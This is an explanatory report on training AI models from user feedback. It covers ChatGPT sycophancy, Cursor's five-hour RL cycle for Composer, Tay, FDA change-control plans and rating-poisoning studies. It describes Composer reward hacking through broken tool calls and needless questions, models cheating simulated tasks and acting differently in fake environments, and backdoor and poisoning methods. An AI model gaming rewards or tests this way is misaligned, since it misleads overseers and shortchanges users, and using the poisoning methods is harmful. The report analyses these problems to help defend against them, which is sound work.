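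### Using ratings only for evaluation

Ratings are still a good way to find conversations worth examining. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users' comments helped expose the sycophantic model within days.

OpenAI now uses some of its feedback to make tests. Its August 2026 tests included conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. An LLM with web access checked the new answers, and OpenAI found about 60% fewer factual errors with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a check, much like a regression test, of whether the new model repeats the specific error the user reported. Users choose the conversations for these tests but don't grade the new answers, so a model can't raise its score by pleasing them.

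These tests tend to miss sycophancy, because someone who enjoys a flattering answer is unlikely to report it. A team that wants to find flattery also needs to read conversations that users rated thumbs-up.

A company could go further and use ratings only to choose between finished versions, not to train them. This would reduce the problem but not remove it. Suppose a team has five candidates that vary equally and independently in usefulness and flattery, and users' approval is the sum of the two. On average, the most popular candidate will be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in both usefulness and flattery. If the team builds each new set of five candidates from the previous winner, flattery will rise by about 4 standard deviations over five updates.

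Keeping ratings out of training still helps, because the candidates then probably differ less in how much they flatter. If they differed only half as much in flattery as in usefulness, each choice would add about a third as much flattery as before. Training on ratings can also push a model towards flattery that no earlier version had, whereas choosing among five versions can only select flattery that one of them already has. In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings to help train HH and then to help select it.

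A more cautious rule would let ratings block a version that users clearly dislike, but not decide which of the others to release. Even this rule favours flattery if the current version is already sycophantic, because users may rate a more honest replacement lower. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Under that kind of pressure, a sycophancy test will do little good unless it can block a release that users like, as OpenAI promised it could. The test should also use a grader that wasn't used in training.

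User approval can also affect a product without changing the models that write the answers. When GPT-5 came out, a separate program called a router sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. According to OpenAI, the router learned continuously from measured correctness, from which responses users preferred and from when they switched models. If users preferred the more flattering of the two models, the router could learn to send more questions to it.

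## Cursor's coding model, retrained from live use every few hours

ChatGPT's router learned from users which model should answer a question. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, went further and used live feedback to change a model's weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrained Composer, its own coding model, from users' reactions as often as every five hours. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) The paper makes a strong case for learning quickly from live use. It also describes two ways Composer learned to avoid penalties without doing the work.

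### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The editor shows the prediction, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

A wrong suggestion is distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next. The model therefore has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward they used. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

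0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will stay silent below that point, without a separate program to estimate *p*. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size. A reward for acceptance alone would favour trivial suggestions, such as a closing bracket.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming they typed the same amount. The main benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old model's acceptance rate was 30%, programmers would have rejected 70 of every 100 suggestions it made, compared with about 49 of the 79 that the new model would have made for the same amount of typing.

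RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) imitated the method on a small scale, outside Cursor. It had too few users, so an LLM judge scored the suggestions instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times its size. But the judge's scores served as both the reward and the final test, so the small model may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. The experiment also can't test Cursor's main argument, which is about real users.

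### Why use real users and recent feedback

Coding models usually learn in simulated environments. The training program gives the model a copy of a codebase and a task, lets it edit files and run commands, and scores the result. It is fairly easy to simulate the computer but not the developer, who may leave out half the requirements or reject working code because it doesn't fit the rest of the project. A company can have another model play the developer, but the coding model then learns to satisfy the simulated developer rather than a real one. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real interactions removes this source of error.

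Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, describes another weakness of simulation in Sequoia Capital's May 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake. It then tries tricks that earn a higher reward there, and behaves differently in the real product. Live training avoids this problem because the model learns in the product itself.

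Cursor's argument for speed comes from the mathematics of training by reward. Let *J* be the model's average reward, *R* the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and π(*a* | *s*) the probability that the model takes that action. The best direction in which to shift the weights is

∇*J* = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)],

where ∇ is the direction that increases a quantity fastest and E is an average over the model's own actions. In practice, the training program averages over recorded actions. The formula holds only if the current model produced those actions. After an update, the old records describe a model that no longer exists.

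Suppose users complain that the agent never runs a project's tests, and one update fixes this. The old complaints no longer apply to the new version. If the company trains on them again, the agent may start running every test even when only a comment has changed. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of overcorrection as a reason to train each version only, or almost only, on the feedback it produced. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the feedback for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

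Live training can't replace simulation, though. In a simulation, the program can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the other two probably contain mistakes worth learning from. A real user's request gets only one attempt, and a failure may just mean that the request was hard, so Cursor has to average over very large batches of interactions. A bad live attempt also wastes a developer's time, not just computing time as in simulation. Cassano adds that people won't use a poor model, so a model has to be good before it can get any live feedback.

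### The five-hour cycle and its results

Jackson and colleagues describe the following cycle:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, across billions of tokens.
2. Software converts those responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to change all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The team runs the new version on several sets of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
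5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the next cycle begins.

Cursor hasn't published its reward formula, and Cassano declined to describe it in the podcast, saying only that the team looks for signs that users were happy or unhappy with the model's work.

The company tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user:

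| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, and none of them depends on users pressing a rating button. But Jackson and colleagues give no starting levels, numbers of users or margins of error, and they don't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of users originally sent a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that only to 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 points would bring it to 6.9%. The test also didn't compare live training with the same amount of extra simulated training, so it can't show how much training on real users contributed.

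Kept code is a fairly good outcome record, because a developer who keeps an edit has usually decided that it is worth having, and nobody has to fill in a survey. But developers also keep code with faults they haven't found. A mistake in handling leap years, for example, can stay in a program until the following February. A developer who stops reading the agent's edits carefully will keep more of them, even if they are no better. Developers also remove code for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a cancelled feature.

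Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to see whether a developer immediately undoes the edit, but much too short to see whether it causes trouble in the finished product. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit had to survive to count as kept in the A/B test.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. At first, the training software discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer could never be penalized for making one.

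Suppose Composer gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and has a 20% chance of succeeding at a difficult task. A genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average. If Composer makes a broken call instead, the software discards the example, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. Training makes genuine attempts less likely because they usually fail. Since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 100%, broken calls become more likely even though they are never directly rewarded. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

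The other hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. With the same invented numbers, a question earns 0, so asking gives a higher average reward than editing whenever the edit's chance of success is below 50%.

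Tab's reward also gives 0 for showing nothing. This is intended, because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, but a needless question doesn't help someone who has asked Composer to do a job. Developers do want a question when the request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues found that their reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking. Without a correction, the share of responses that contained edits would have fallen steeply.

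The team changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate but didn't publish the new formula. One possible fix is to subtract a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.2 in the example, Composer should edit whenever its chance of success is above 40%, rather than 50%. Too high a penalty would make it guess when it ought to ask, as the Argonne assistant sometimes did with its new prompt.

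This hack can also inflate the kept-code figure. Suppose 100 developers each make one request. Eighty requests are easy, and developers keep 95% of the resulting edits. The other 20 are risky, and developers keep only half of those edits. If Composer attempts everything, developers keep 86 of 100 edits, or 86%. If it only asks questions in the 20 risky cases, they keep 76 of 80 edits, or 95%, but ten fewer developers get code they can use. A company that measures kept edits should also report how many requests led to an edit. Cursor tracks this internally but didn't include it in the A/B results.

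### Whether a hack works as a bug report

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores feedback. But they argue that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object. Each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report that the team can use to improve its training.

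Cursor's argument holds, as the company itself says, only if the reward truly captures what users want, and in a reward hack it doesn't. When Composer asked needless questions, some developers were presumably annoyed, but their annoyance didn't lower the reward enough to stop the behaviour. The team found the problem by monitoring the editing rate. An ordinary bug report comes from somebody who has noticed a fault, but a reward hack produces a good score, so somebody has to question the score to find the fault.

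Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes simulated training tasks in which the company removed a feature from a program and asked the model to write it again. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out from it what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled a Java library, turning the compiled program back into readable code, to reconstruct an interface. Engineers found both tricks with AI monitoring tools, without complaints from users. Close monitoring can therefore expose hacks in simulation too, and it is still needed when a model learns from live use.

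Live users probably help catch hacks that annoy them quickly and often. They help much less when the hack pleases them, as with sycophancy, or when they can't see the harm. An agent that falsely reports that all tests pass might get fewer dissatisfied follow-ups for a while. If it also writes code with a hidden security flaw, developers may keep that code for years.

When a model is updated every few hours, a hack that starts on Monday morning can grow stronger through four or five updates by Tuesday. But once engineers understand the hack, they can release a corrected model within hours, whereas a company that updates its model every three months may leave users with the fault for the rest of the quarter.

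### Making a benchmark from committed code

Each new version of Composer must pass CursorBench, among other checks, before release. Cursor builds this benchmark from its own engineers' work, as Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. When an engineer commits code (saves it to the project's official history), a tool called Cursor Blame can trace the code back to the request that led an agent to write it. This pairs a real request with a solution that somebody accepted.

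*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes an example in which an engineer complained that a program had reported "failed after 3 attempts" even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The engineer asked the agent to check the logs, which also contained unrelated warnings, and fix the problem. The cause was a bug in a tool that translates the code for older systems. The bug let the error from one attempt carry over to the next. The agent had to work this out from a short, informal message.

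CursorBench tasks are messier than those in most public coding benchmarks. The typical task has a 390-character description and a solution that changes 181 lines. In two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports in public projects, the typical solution changes 7 to 10 lines. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, describes a task that consists of an error log and the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model accepts the mistake.

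Such loose requests can have several good solutions, and requiring an exact match with the committed code would reject correct work, so Cursor uses AI agents as graders. Some of the hardest requests never become tasks, because if an agent failed and the engineer gave up, there may be no committed code to trace.

Cursor renews the benchmark every few months because developers' requests change, models improve, and old questions can end up in training data. Jain points out that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce its solutions from memory. Nearly 60% of the problems that models still failed had flawed tests.

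Renewal makes scores hard to compare over time. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 67.2% on version 3.2, according to Cursor, and 40.9% on version 4.1, probably because version 4.0 had added long, difficult tasks. On 1 December 2026, the current version was 4.1, and the leaderboard from Cursor included these results:

| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
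| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 40.9% | $7.60 |

The list contains no version of Composer. The last published score for Composer 2.5 was 56.1% on version 3.2, at $0.44 per task. The leader scored 70.5% but cost $17.32 per task.

### When the company sets its own test

Cursor builds models, writes the CursorBench benchmark, runs it and publishes the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also lists CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

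The results for Composer 2 suggest that CursorBench may favour Cursor's own models. Cursor built Composer 2 by further training an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5. When Cursor ran both models itself, Composer 2 scored higher than Kimi K2.5 by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench (a public test of command-line work) and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor had trained Composer 2 on tasks similar to those in CursorBench, with the same software around it. It had also chosen the base model partly by how well it predicted Cursor's own code, which is where many of the benchmark's tasks come from. The larger gain on CursorBench could also mean that it measures useful skills that the public tests miss.

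Cursor has reported benchmark results that don't flatter it. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% on the version where Composer 2 scored 61.3%, and Grok 4.7, which Cursor helped to train, is in 22nd place on the current leaderboard. Cursor's staff also check surprising results. When Claude Fable 5 set a record of 72.9%, they suspected cheating and read the model's traces on the hardest tasks before accepting the score.

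Keeping the tasks private hasn't fully protected them either. *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that using the company's own sessions completely avoids contamination from training data. A few months later, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an old copy of the company's codebase had accidentally gone into that model's training. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, marked it with a warning on the leaderboard, and couldn't say how much the mistake had helped. Keeping a benchmark private helps protect it from other companies' training, but its owner has the most opportunities to train on it by accident.

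A team that uses the same tests for every release can also gradually fit the model to them, as happens with repeated changes to a prompt. At one release every five hours, Cursor could run CursorBench on Composer more than 140 times a month. Cursor partly avoids this problem by also running experiments on live users. Jain says these experiments catch declines the benchmark misses, such as work that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to a developer.

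### Live learning or a fast controlled update

Composer doesn't learn during a conversation. Each version stays fixed for hours while Cursor trains the next one, which must pass tests before users get it. In these respects the process is a controlled update. Cursor can also go back to an earlier version if it keeps the old weights.

It is less clear whether a person approves each new version. Jackson and colleagues write that "we" run the tests and deploy the new version if the results are good, which could mean that either an engineer or software decides each time. They also don't describe a staged release, in which a few users get each version first. They don't mention any tests before release in their account of Tab, which has an even shorter cycle.

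If no person approves each version, the process is live learning with an automatic release gate. People still design the reward, choose the tests and monitor the results, but they supervise the process as a whole rather than each change. That can be reasonable for a coding tool, because developers can read an edit before keeping it and undo it afterwards. Updating a hospital alert as often would be much harder to justify. Even for coding, the gate has to catch the effects of misleading feedback, including any that users send on purpose.

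### The case for continual learning

Supporters of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, want to extend this approach far beyond coding. They argue partly that a fixed model becomes outdated, as the news questions and the Alibaba sports assistant showed. Companies can fix much of that by editing documents, but some knowledge is hard to write down. For example, Cassano says that the exact behaviour of certain tools is difficult to describe briefly in a prompt, but that training can teach the model how best to use them.

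Feedback from use can also help fit a model to a particular group of people, which a general benchmark can't do. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations, whose code may follow unusual patterns. A bank with its own programming conventions could get a model that has learned them from its developers' corrections. The market research firm IDC (2026) argues that this kind of advantage grows over time, because a company with one product has tighter feedback loops and can improve exactly what its customers care about.

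Waiting can also do harm, as at Airbnb. If Composer 1.5's improvements were real, every week of delay would have meant more discarded edits and more frustrated developers. People harmed by such delays rarely appear in incident reports. The argument against waiting is strongest when mistakes are easy to reverse, feedback is plentiful, and success is easy to recognise. Coding meets the first two conditions better than most work does, but meets the third only partly.

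### Forgetting a little at a time

The main technical objection is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills during new training. This can happen because the same weights support many abilities. Developers' requests also cover some skills far more than others. If few developers use an old language such as Fortran, live feedback will do little to stop the model from getting worse at it.

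IDC considers this less of a problem for Cursor than for general AI companies, because a model that only writes code doesn't need to preserve its other abilities. That argument is reasonable for abilities like writing poetry or giving medical advice, but coding itself includes many skills. Cursor also no longer builds only coding models. Grok 4.5, from July 2026, was its first model meant for more than software engineering, including finance and legal work. Repeated training on coding feedback could damage more of the abilities that such a model needs.

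In 2025, Singh and colleagues found almost no loss of general knowledge in a small model trained on Chatbot Arena data, but Liu and colleagues found a clearer drop on WildBench after training on answers that used feedback. Both studies trained small models for a single round, so they are weak evidence about a large model that changes more than a hundred times a month. The main results in *Composer 2 Technical Report* cover only coding, where the model improved on its base.

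Small losses could add up without any one release looking bad. If each update lowered the success rate on Fortran tasks by 0.1 percentage points, the rate would fall by 14 points after 140 updates. By the formula in Kübler and colleagues' study, a team would need about 620,000 test cases to reliably detect one such step if 10% of results flip between versions, but only about 60 to detect the whole decline, even if 20% flip. A team that updates this often should therefore include rare skills in its tests and compare each new version with both the previous one and one from a month ago.

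Training methods can also slow the loss. Cursor's simulated training for Composer 2 included a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. RLinf instead used very small updates for the same reason. Training on recent feedback may also help, because it adjusts what the model already does and doesn't push it towards text from another source. None of these guarantees that the model will keep a particular skill, so the tests are still necessary.

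### After SpaceX bought Cursor

It isn't clear whether Cursor still retrains a model from live use every few hours. In the May 2026 podcast, Cassano described the practice as current and said the team was trying to shorten the cycle. By then Cursor had a partnership with SpaceX, which Cursor said gave it access to far more computing power for training.

Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that SpaceX completed the purchase in August and that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November. The product kept Cursor's agent software, which now also runs SpaceX's command-line coding tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Neither the purchase nor the new name would have required Cursor to stop live training.

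Cursor certainly kept learning from its users, though more slowly. Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, from November 2026, describes a long training run on problems that take many hours and doesn't mention real-time training. But Cursor had said in July that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size, so the live cycle may have continued with those models.

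Longer tasks would make the five-hour cycle harder to maintain. If an agent works for six hours before a developer sees the result, the feedback can't arrive in time for the next update. Jackson and colleagues expected feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the developer would judge a finished piece of work. Cassano expected that the team would eventually have to lengthen the cycle again.

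## Planted feedback, from Microsoft's Tay to poisoned ratings

Developers' reactions taught Composer to ask needless questions, and ChatGPT users' ratings favoured flattery, but neither group meant to teach these habits. Other people may give false feedback on purpose, for example to make a system repeat a rumour or write unsafe code. This planted feedback can change a model through training, and it can also get into the tests that ought to catch the change.

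### What happened to Tay

The best-known example of planted feedback is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, although it may not actually be one. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated the slang of a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft said Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, including a denial of the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts.

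Microsoft at first linked the messages to learning, saying in a statement, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the apology it published two days after the launch, blames a coordinated attack by some users on a vulnerability that the company had overlooked, but doesn't identify the vulnerability.

Tay would repeat any text if a user told it to "repeat after me", and The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that many of the worst posts were made this way. A screenshot of such a post shows only that somebody typed the words, not that Tay had learned an opinion.

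Other offensive posts weren't repetitions. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay brought up Hitler. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats this as something Tay learned from the trolls, but it could also have come from the public data Microsoft trained Tay on before the launch. Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, traced one admired reply to an identical post from a month earlier, and argues that many of the worst posts were also copies of old material. Smerity thinks Tay may not have learned from its live conversations at all.

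Without Microsoft's logs, nobody can say how much each cause contributed, and each would have needed a different fix. Reviewing what Tay learned wouldn't have stopped the repeat command, which needed no learning, and removing the command would have left any offensive training data in place. Staff couldn't have checked each post before it appeared, because Tay averaged about 100 a minute.

### Changing a model with ordinary ratings

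A recent experiment gives clearer evidence that users can plant false claims. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, first posted in July 2025) studied an attacker who, like any user, can only ask questions and rate the answers. The attacker can't write training examples directly, because the model writes every answer. Instead, the attacker words questions so that the model sometimes makes the false claim, then rates those answers up and the correct ones down. If the company trains on the ratings, the model may also make the claim to other people.

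The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One person spending a minute on each rating could produce 200 in under three and a half hours.

One of the false claims described an invented animal as real. Before the attack, the model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded the requests. Each question had only two options, so a model that was merely unsure would choose the false one half the time. The 51% may therefore reflect confusion more than a new belief, but confusion is a less likely explanation for the 65%. With false financial news, the figure reached 81%, but it had started higher, at 34%.

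The attack also taught the model to write code that skips a check on a website's identity, which can let someone intercept private data. This flaw appeared in 60% of answers to open-ended coding requests. This result is the most worrying, because people normally ask for code this way and the flawed program still works. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same after the attacks, so a team relying on such a test would have seen nothing wrong.

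False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them planted, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them planted, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between familiar habits, such as ways of writing code, than to overturn a fact it has learned.

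The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but both rates are much lower than 65%.

The researchers simulated the feedback logs and didn't attack any commercial system, which might filter out such ratings. They did try the first step on GPT-5, which produced the unwanted claim in 43% of trials. This shows that an attacker could get a leading model to write answers containing the claim and then rate them, but not that OpenAI's models would learn from those ratings.

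### Why honest users may not dilute an attack

A few dishonest people can't change an average much. If 100 of a product's 10,100 reviewers give it one star out of spite, its score falls by less than 0.04 of a star. Honest feedback gives less protection in training, because most of it is about something other than what the dishonest feedback targets.

Suppose the kitchen shop collects 10,000 honest ratings, and an attacker adds 100 supporting a false claim about one kettle. If only five of the honest ratings concern that kettle, the attacker has supplied 95% of the feedback about it. The other 9,995 honest ratings are about refunds and late parcels, so they don't contradict the claim.

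Hillel and colleagues propose much the same explanation for their own dilution test. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, where the attacker writes training documents instead of rating answers. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Hidden behaviour that appears only after such a trigger is called a backdoor.

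One hundred planted documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues also planted examples in the further training of finished models, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

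The trigger probably explains part of this. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the phrase, so training on it doesn't teach a model to stop responding with gibberish, whereas accurate text would more often contradict a false claim about a popular product. Further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that companies normally do before release.

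Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. Each request contained the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. But after the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written for other users without the instruction, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

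With the planted lists alone, training can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task, because the two always occur together. The ordinary lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for *L*, the share of the planted trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *qn*<sub>c</sub>)).

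Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 planted examples alone give an *L* of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

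The experiments mostly used two small language models and data the researchers built for the purpose, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. Clarke and colleagues also cite studies in which clean data did weaken an attack. In one, planted examples failed to create a backdoor that worked on every request when they made up less than about 5% of the human preferences between answers. Such a backdoor is probably harder to teach than a preference for one headline, which may explain why 1% was enough in Hillel and colleagues' dilution test. A company with many honest users may still be safe from a particular attack, but it can't work that out from the number of users.

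### Defences in training and release

None of these three papers tests a defence against planted ratings, so the case for each defence rests mainly on how the attacks work.

The easiest defence to set up is a limit on how many ratings from one user can enter training. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 200 ratings also needs 40 accounts. The limit should be a fixed number rather than a share of the data, because 1% of 10,000 ratings would still allow each user 100, which was enough for the attack in the dilution test. Limits do little where accounts are free and easy to open, and they discard honest feedback from the people who use a product most.

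Recording where each rating came from helps a team recover after it notices an attack. If it has stored the account, time and model version with each rating, it can find others from the same source, remove them and retrain from a version that predates them. It should also keep the whole conversation, because the strange requests are the easiest sign to spot in Hillel and colleagues' attack, and a database of only answers and ratings would have lost them. But the text that the model trains on shouldn't include labels of origin. Clarke and colleagues point out that a template or tag peculiar to one source could act as a trigger, and suggest removing or standardising such features, though they haven't tested this.

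At Argonne, experts review changes before they reach the assistant, and an expert can reject a false refund period in seconds. But nobody can read every rating on a popular service, and a random sample is a poor way to find an attack. If 100 of 10,100 ratings are planted, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Grouping the ratings by subject first would work better, since 100 similar ratings about one kettle would stand out.

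Some planted data looks harmless even to an expert. Nobody reading the number lists would have found German in them. Training a trial model on the suspicious lists alone would not have exposed the problem, because the lists had no effect until the researchers added clean data. A more reliable check is to train one model on all the data and another on everything except the suspicious records, then compare the two. Even then, the team would miss the German unless one of its test prompts mentioned Michael.

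The last defence is a release gate whose questions and pass rules attackers can't influence. Besides general knowledge, the gate should test subjects that somebody might want to attack, such as prices, safety advice and the security of code, though an attacker can still pick a subject that nobody thought to test. Software can scan every program the model writes for a disabled identity check. Factual tests should include both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, because the claim about the invented animal appeared in answers to multiple-choice questions but hardly at all in answers to open-ended ones.

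At Cursor's fastest pace, ratings planted in the morning could affect users by the afternoon, leaving little time for most of these checks.

### When planted feedback becomes a test

Suppose several people falsely tell the kitchen shop's assistant that ordinary goods have a 60-day refund period, and an engineer turns one of these corrections into a test case. The test will then reject correct answers, as would any test made from a mistaken correction. Later training on honest data may gradually weaken a false claim in a model's weights, but a bad test will keep rejecting correct answers until somebody removes it.

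The damage is worse when training data and test cases come from the same feedback. If a team collects 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them planted, and sets aside 200 at random as a benchmark, about 20 of those cases will reward the false claim. A model that did not learn the claim can then score at most about 90%, while one that learned it can score 100%, so the release gate would favour the poisoned model.

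An attacker can also distort a benchmark with complaints that are all true. Suppose 150 cases come from ordinary users and 50 from a group that floods the shop with complaints about one rare product. Version A passes 120 of the ordinary cases and 10 of the group's, or 130 in all. Version B passes 105 and 30, or 135, so it scores higher even though it is worse for most customers. Keeping only one or two cases for each fault, as the engineer did with the eleven refund complaints, greatly reduces this problem.

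Checking each correction against the shop's written policy, as the returns manager did, would catch the 60-day claim. If a planted correction gets through anyway, the team can use the record of its origin to find every test case that came from it. The team should then recalculate the scores without those cases, because they may have determined which version was released.

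## Rules for changing medical and other high-risk AI after approval

A kitchen shop can remove a bad refund test and release a repaired assistant the same afternoon. The maker of an alarm for intensive care patients usually can't release changes that quickly, because US law requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for changes that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is a poor fit for a model that its maker could improve every few months using new patient records.

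A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get some of these changes authorised in advance. The maker describes the changes and the tests they must pass, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan exactly. FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress put it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

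FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published in August 2025. It replaced a December 2024 edition, which is available as a transcript from Innolitics, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reports that the update removed references to the Biden administration's AI policies. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the August edition, and its summary matches the 2024 text on the three parts of a plan, the kinds of update a plan can cover and the six example scenarios. The finer details below come from the 2024 text, and their wording may have changed.

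The guidance consists of recommendations, and makers do not have to have a plan. But if a maker departs from an authorised plan, its device can become illegal to sell, and FDA can act to stop sales or seize the devices.

### The three parts of a plan

One of FDA's example scenarios concerns software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms. A plan for this change could look like this:

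| Part of the plan | What the maker writes | For the patient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What will change | Fewer false alarms, with almost no loss in the share of unstable patients detected |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release the change | Where the new data will come from, what result counts as a pass, how hospitals will learn of the update |
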